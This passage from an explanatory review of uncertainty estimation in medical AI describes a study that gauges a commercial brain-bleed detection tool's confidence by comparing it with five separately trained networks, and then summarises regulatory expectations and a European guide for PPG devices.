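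None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. The pharmacists and physicians worked with stored images, and the mammography study applied its rule to past examinations. A prospective trial would need to randomly assign real cases to care with or without the uncertainty estimates, and to count missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests as well as correct decisions.

### Checking a commercial tool with five other networks

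A hospital that buys an AI tool usually can't sample its weights, because the manufacturer doesn't provide access to them. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, measured confidence without that access for a commercial tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five networks with different designs to do the same task. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the share that agree with the tool is a measure of confidence.

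They tested the method on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed bleeding. The totals in the study add up only if its "positive" and "negative" cases are the tool's predictions, which gives this table:

| Tool's result | Do all five networks agree? | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Yes | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleeding | No | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleeding | Yes | 847 | 117 | 12% |
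| No bleeding | No | 697 | 415 | 37% |

The tool errs more often when its networks disagree. At least one network disagreed on 45% of the scans, and these scans contain 77% of the errors. All six networks were wrong together in the other 138 errors, 117 of which were missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong result could give doctors false confidence. The risk would be lower in ordinary use, where bleeding is less common. If 15% of scans showed bleeding, about 3% of the unanimous "no bleeding" results would be wrong instead of 12%.

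Flagging every disagreement would create too much work, so Fang and colleagues used different thresholds for the two results. A "bleeding" result counted as doubtful if at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a "no bleeding" result only if none did. They then assumed that a radiologist would review each doubtful scan and always read it correctly.

When 15% of scans showed bleeding, accuracy for "bleeding" results rose by 11% relative to the tool alone, with false alarms on 0.45% of scans. For "no bleeding" results, accuracy rose by 3.4% with 1.1% false alarms when 30% of scans showed bleeding, but by only 0.4% with 1.4% false alarms when 5% did. The gains in practice would be smaller because radiologists also miss subtle bleeds.

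Disagreement between the tool and separately trained models can reveal a mistake that the tool would repeat in every pass, which the between-pass variance would miss. However, it doesn't measure the tool's own epistemic uncertainty.

The method also needs its own labelled data. Fang and colleagues trained the five networks on 18,370 scans, although the benefit began to level off at around 10,000. A hospital could track agreement from week to week, since a sudden shift might mean that its patients or scanners had changed.

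### Regulation and the European guide

*OmniMed-Jev* reports that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and referral behaviour for each case, and cites EU legislation from 2024 among its sources. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, has proposed evaluating AI throughout its working life. Fang and colleagues say the proposal includes continuous monitoring after a hospital installs a tool, and risk assessments for individual cases. As these sources describe them, the expectations concern disclosure and monitoring, and don't include a maximum calibration error or a variance above which a doctor must take over.

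In their European guide to PPG devices, Harris and colleagues recommend first choosing a method that expresses uncertainty in the form the task needs, such as an interval for blood pressure. They then advise developers to try a range of settings, test reliability within each class and at each level of stated uncertainty, and choose the best balance between reliability and accuracy. They generally prefer methods that model both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They also suggest plotting stated uncertainty against observed error to show where a network is overconfident or too cautious.

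Most of this advice is sound, provided that the developer defines the classes by predicted rather than true diagnosis. But a clinic also has to decide whether to keep or discard an estimate, and Harris and colleagues leave the thresholds for that decision to future work, along with a reliable way to test the uncertainty of a single patient's result.
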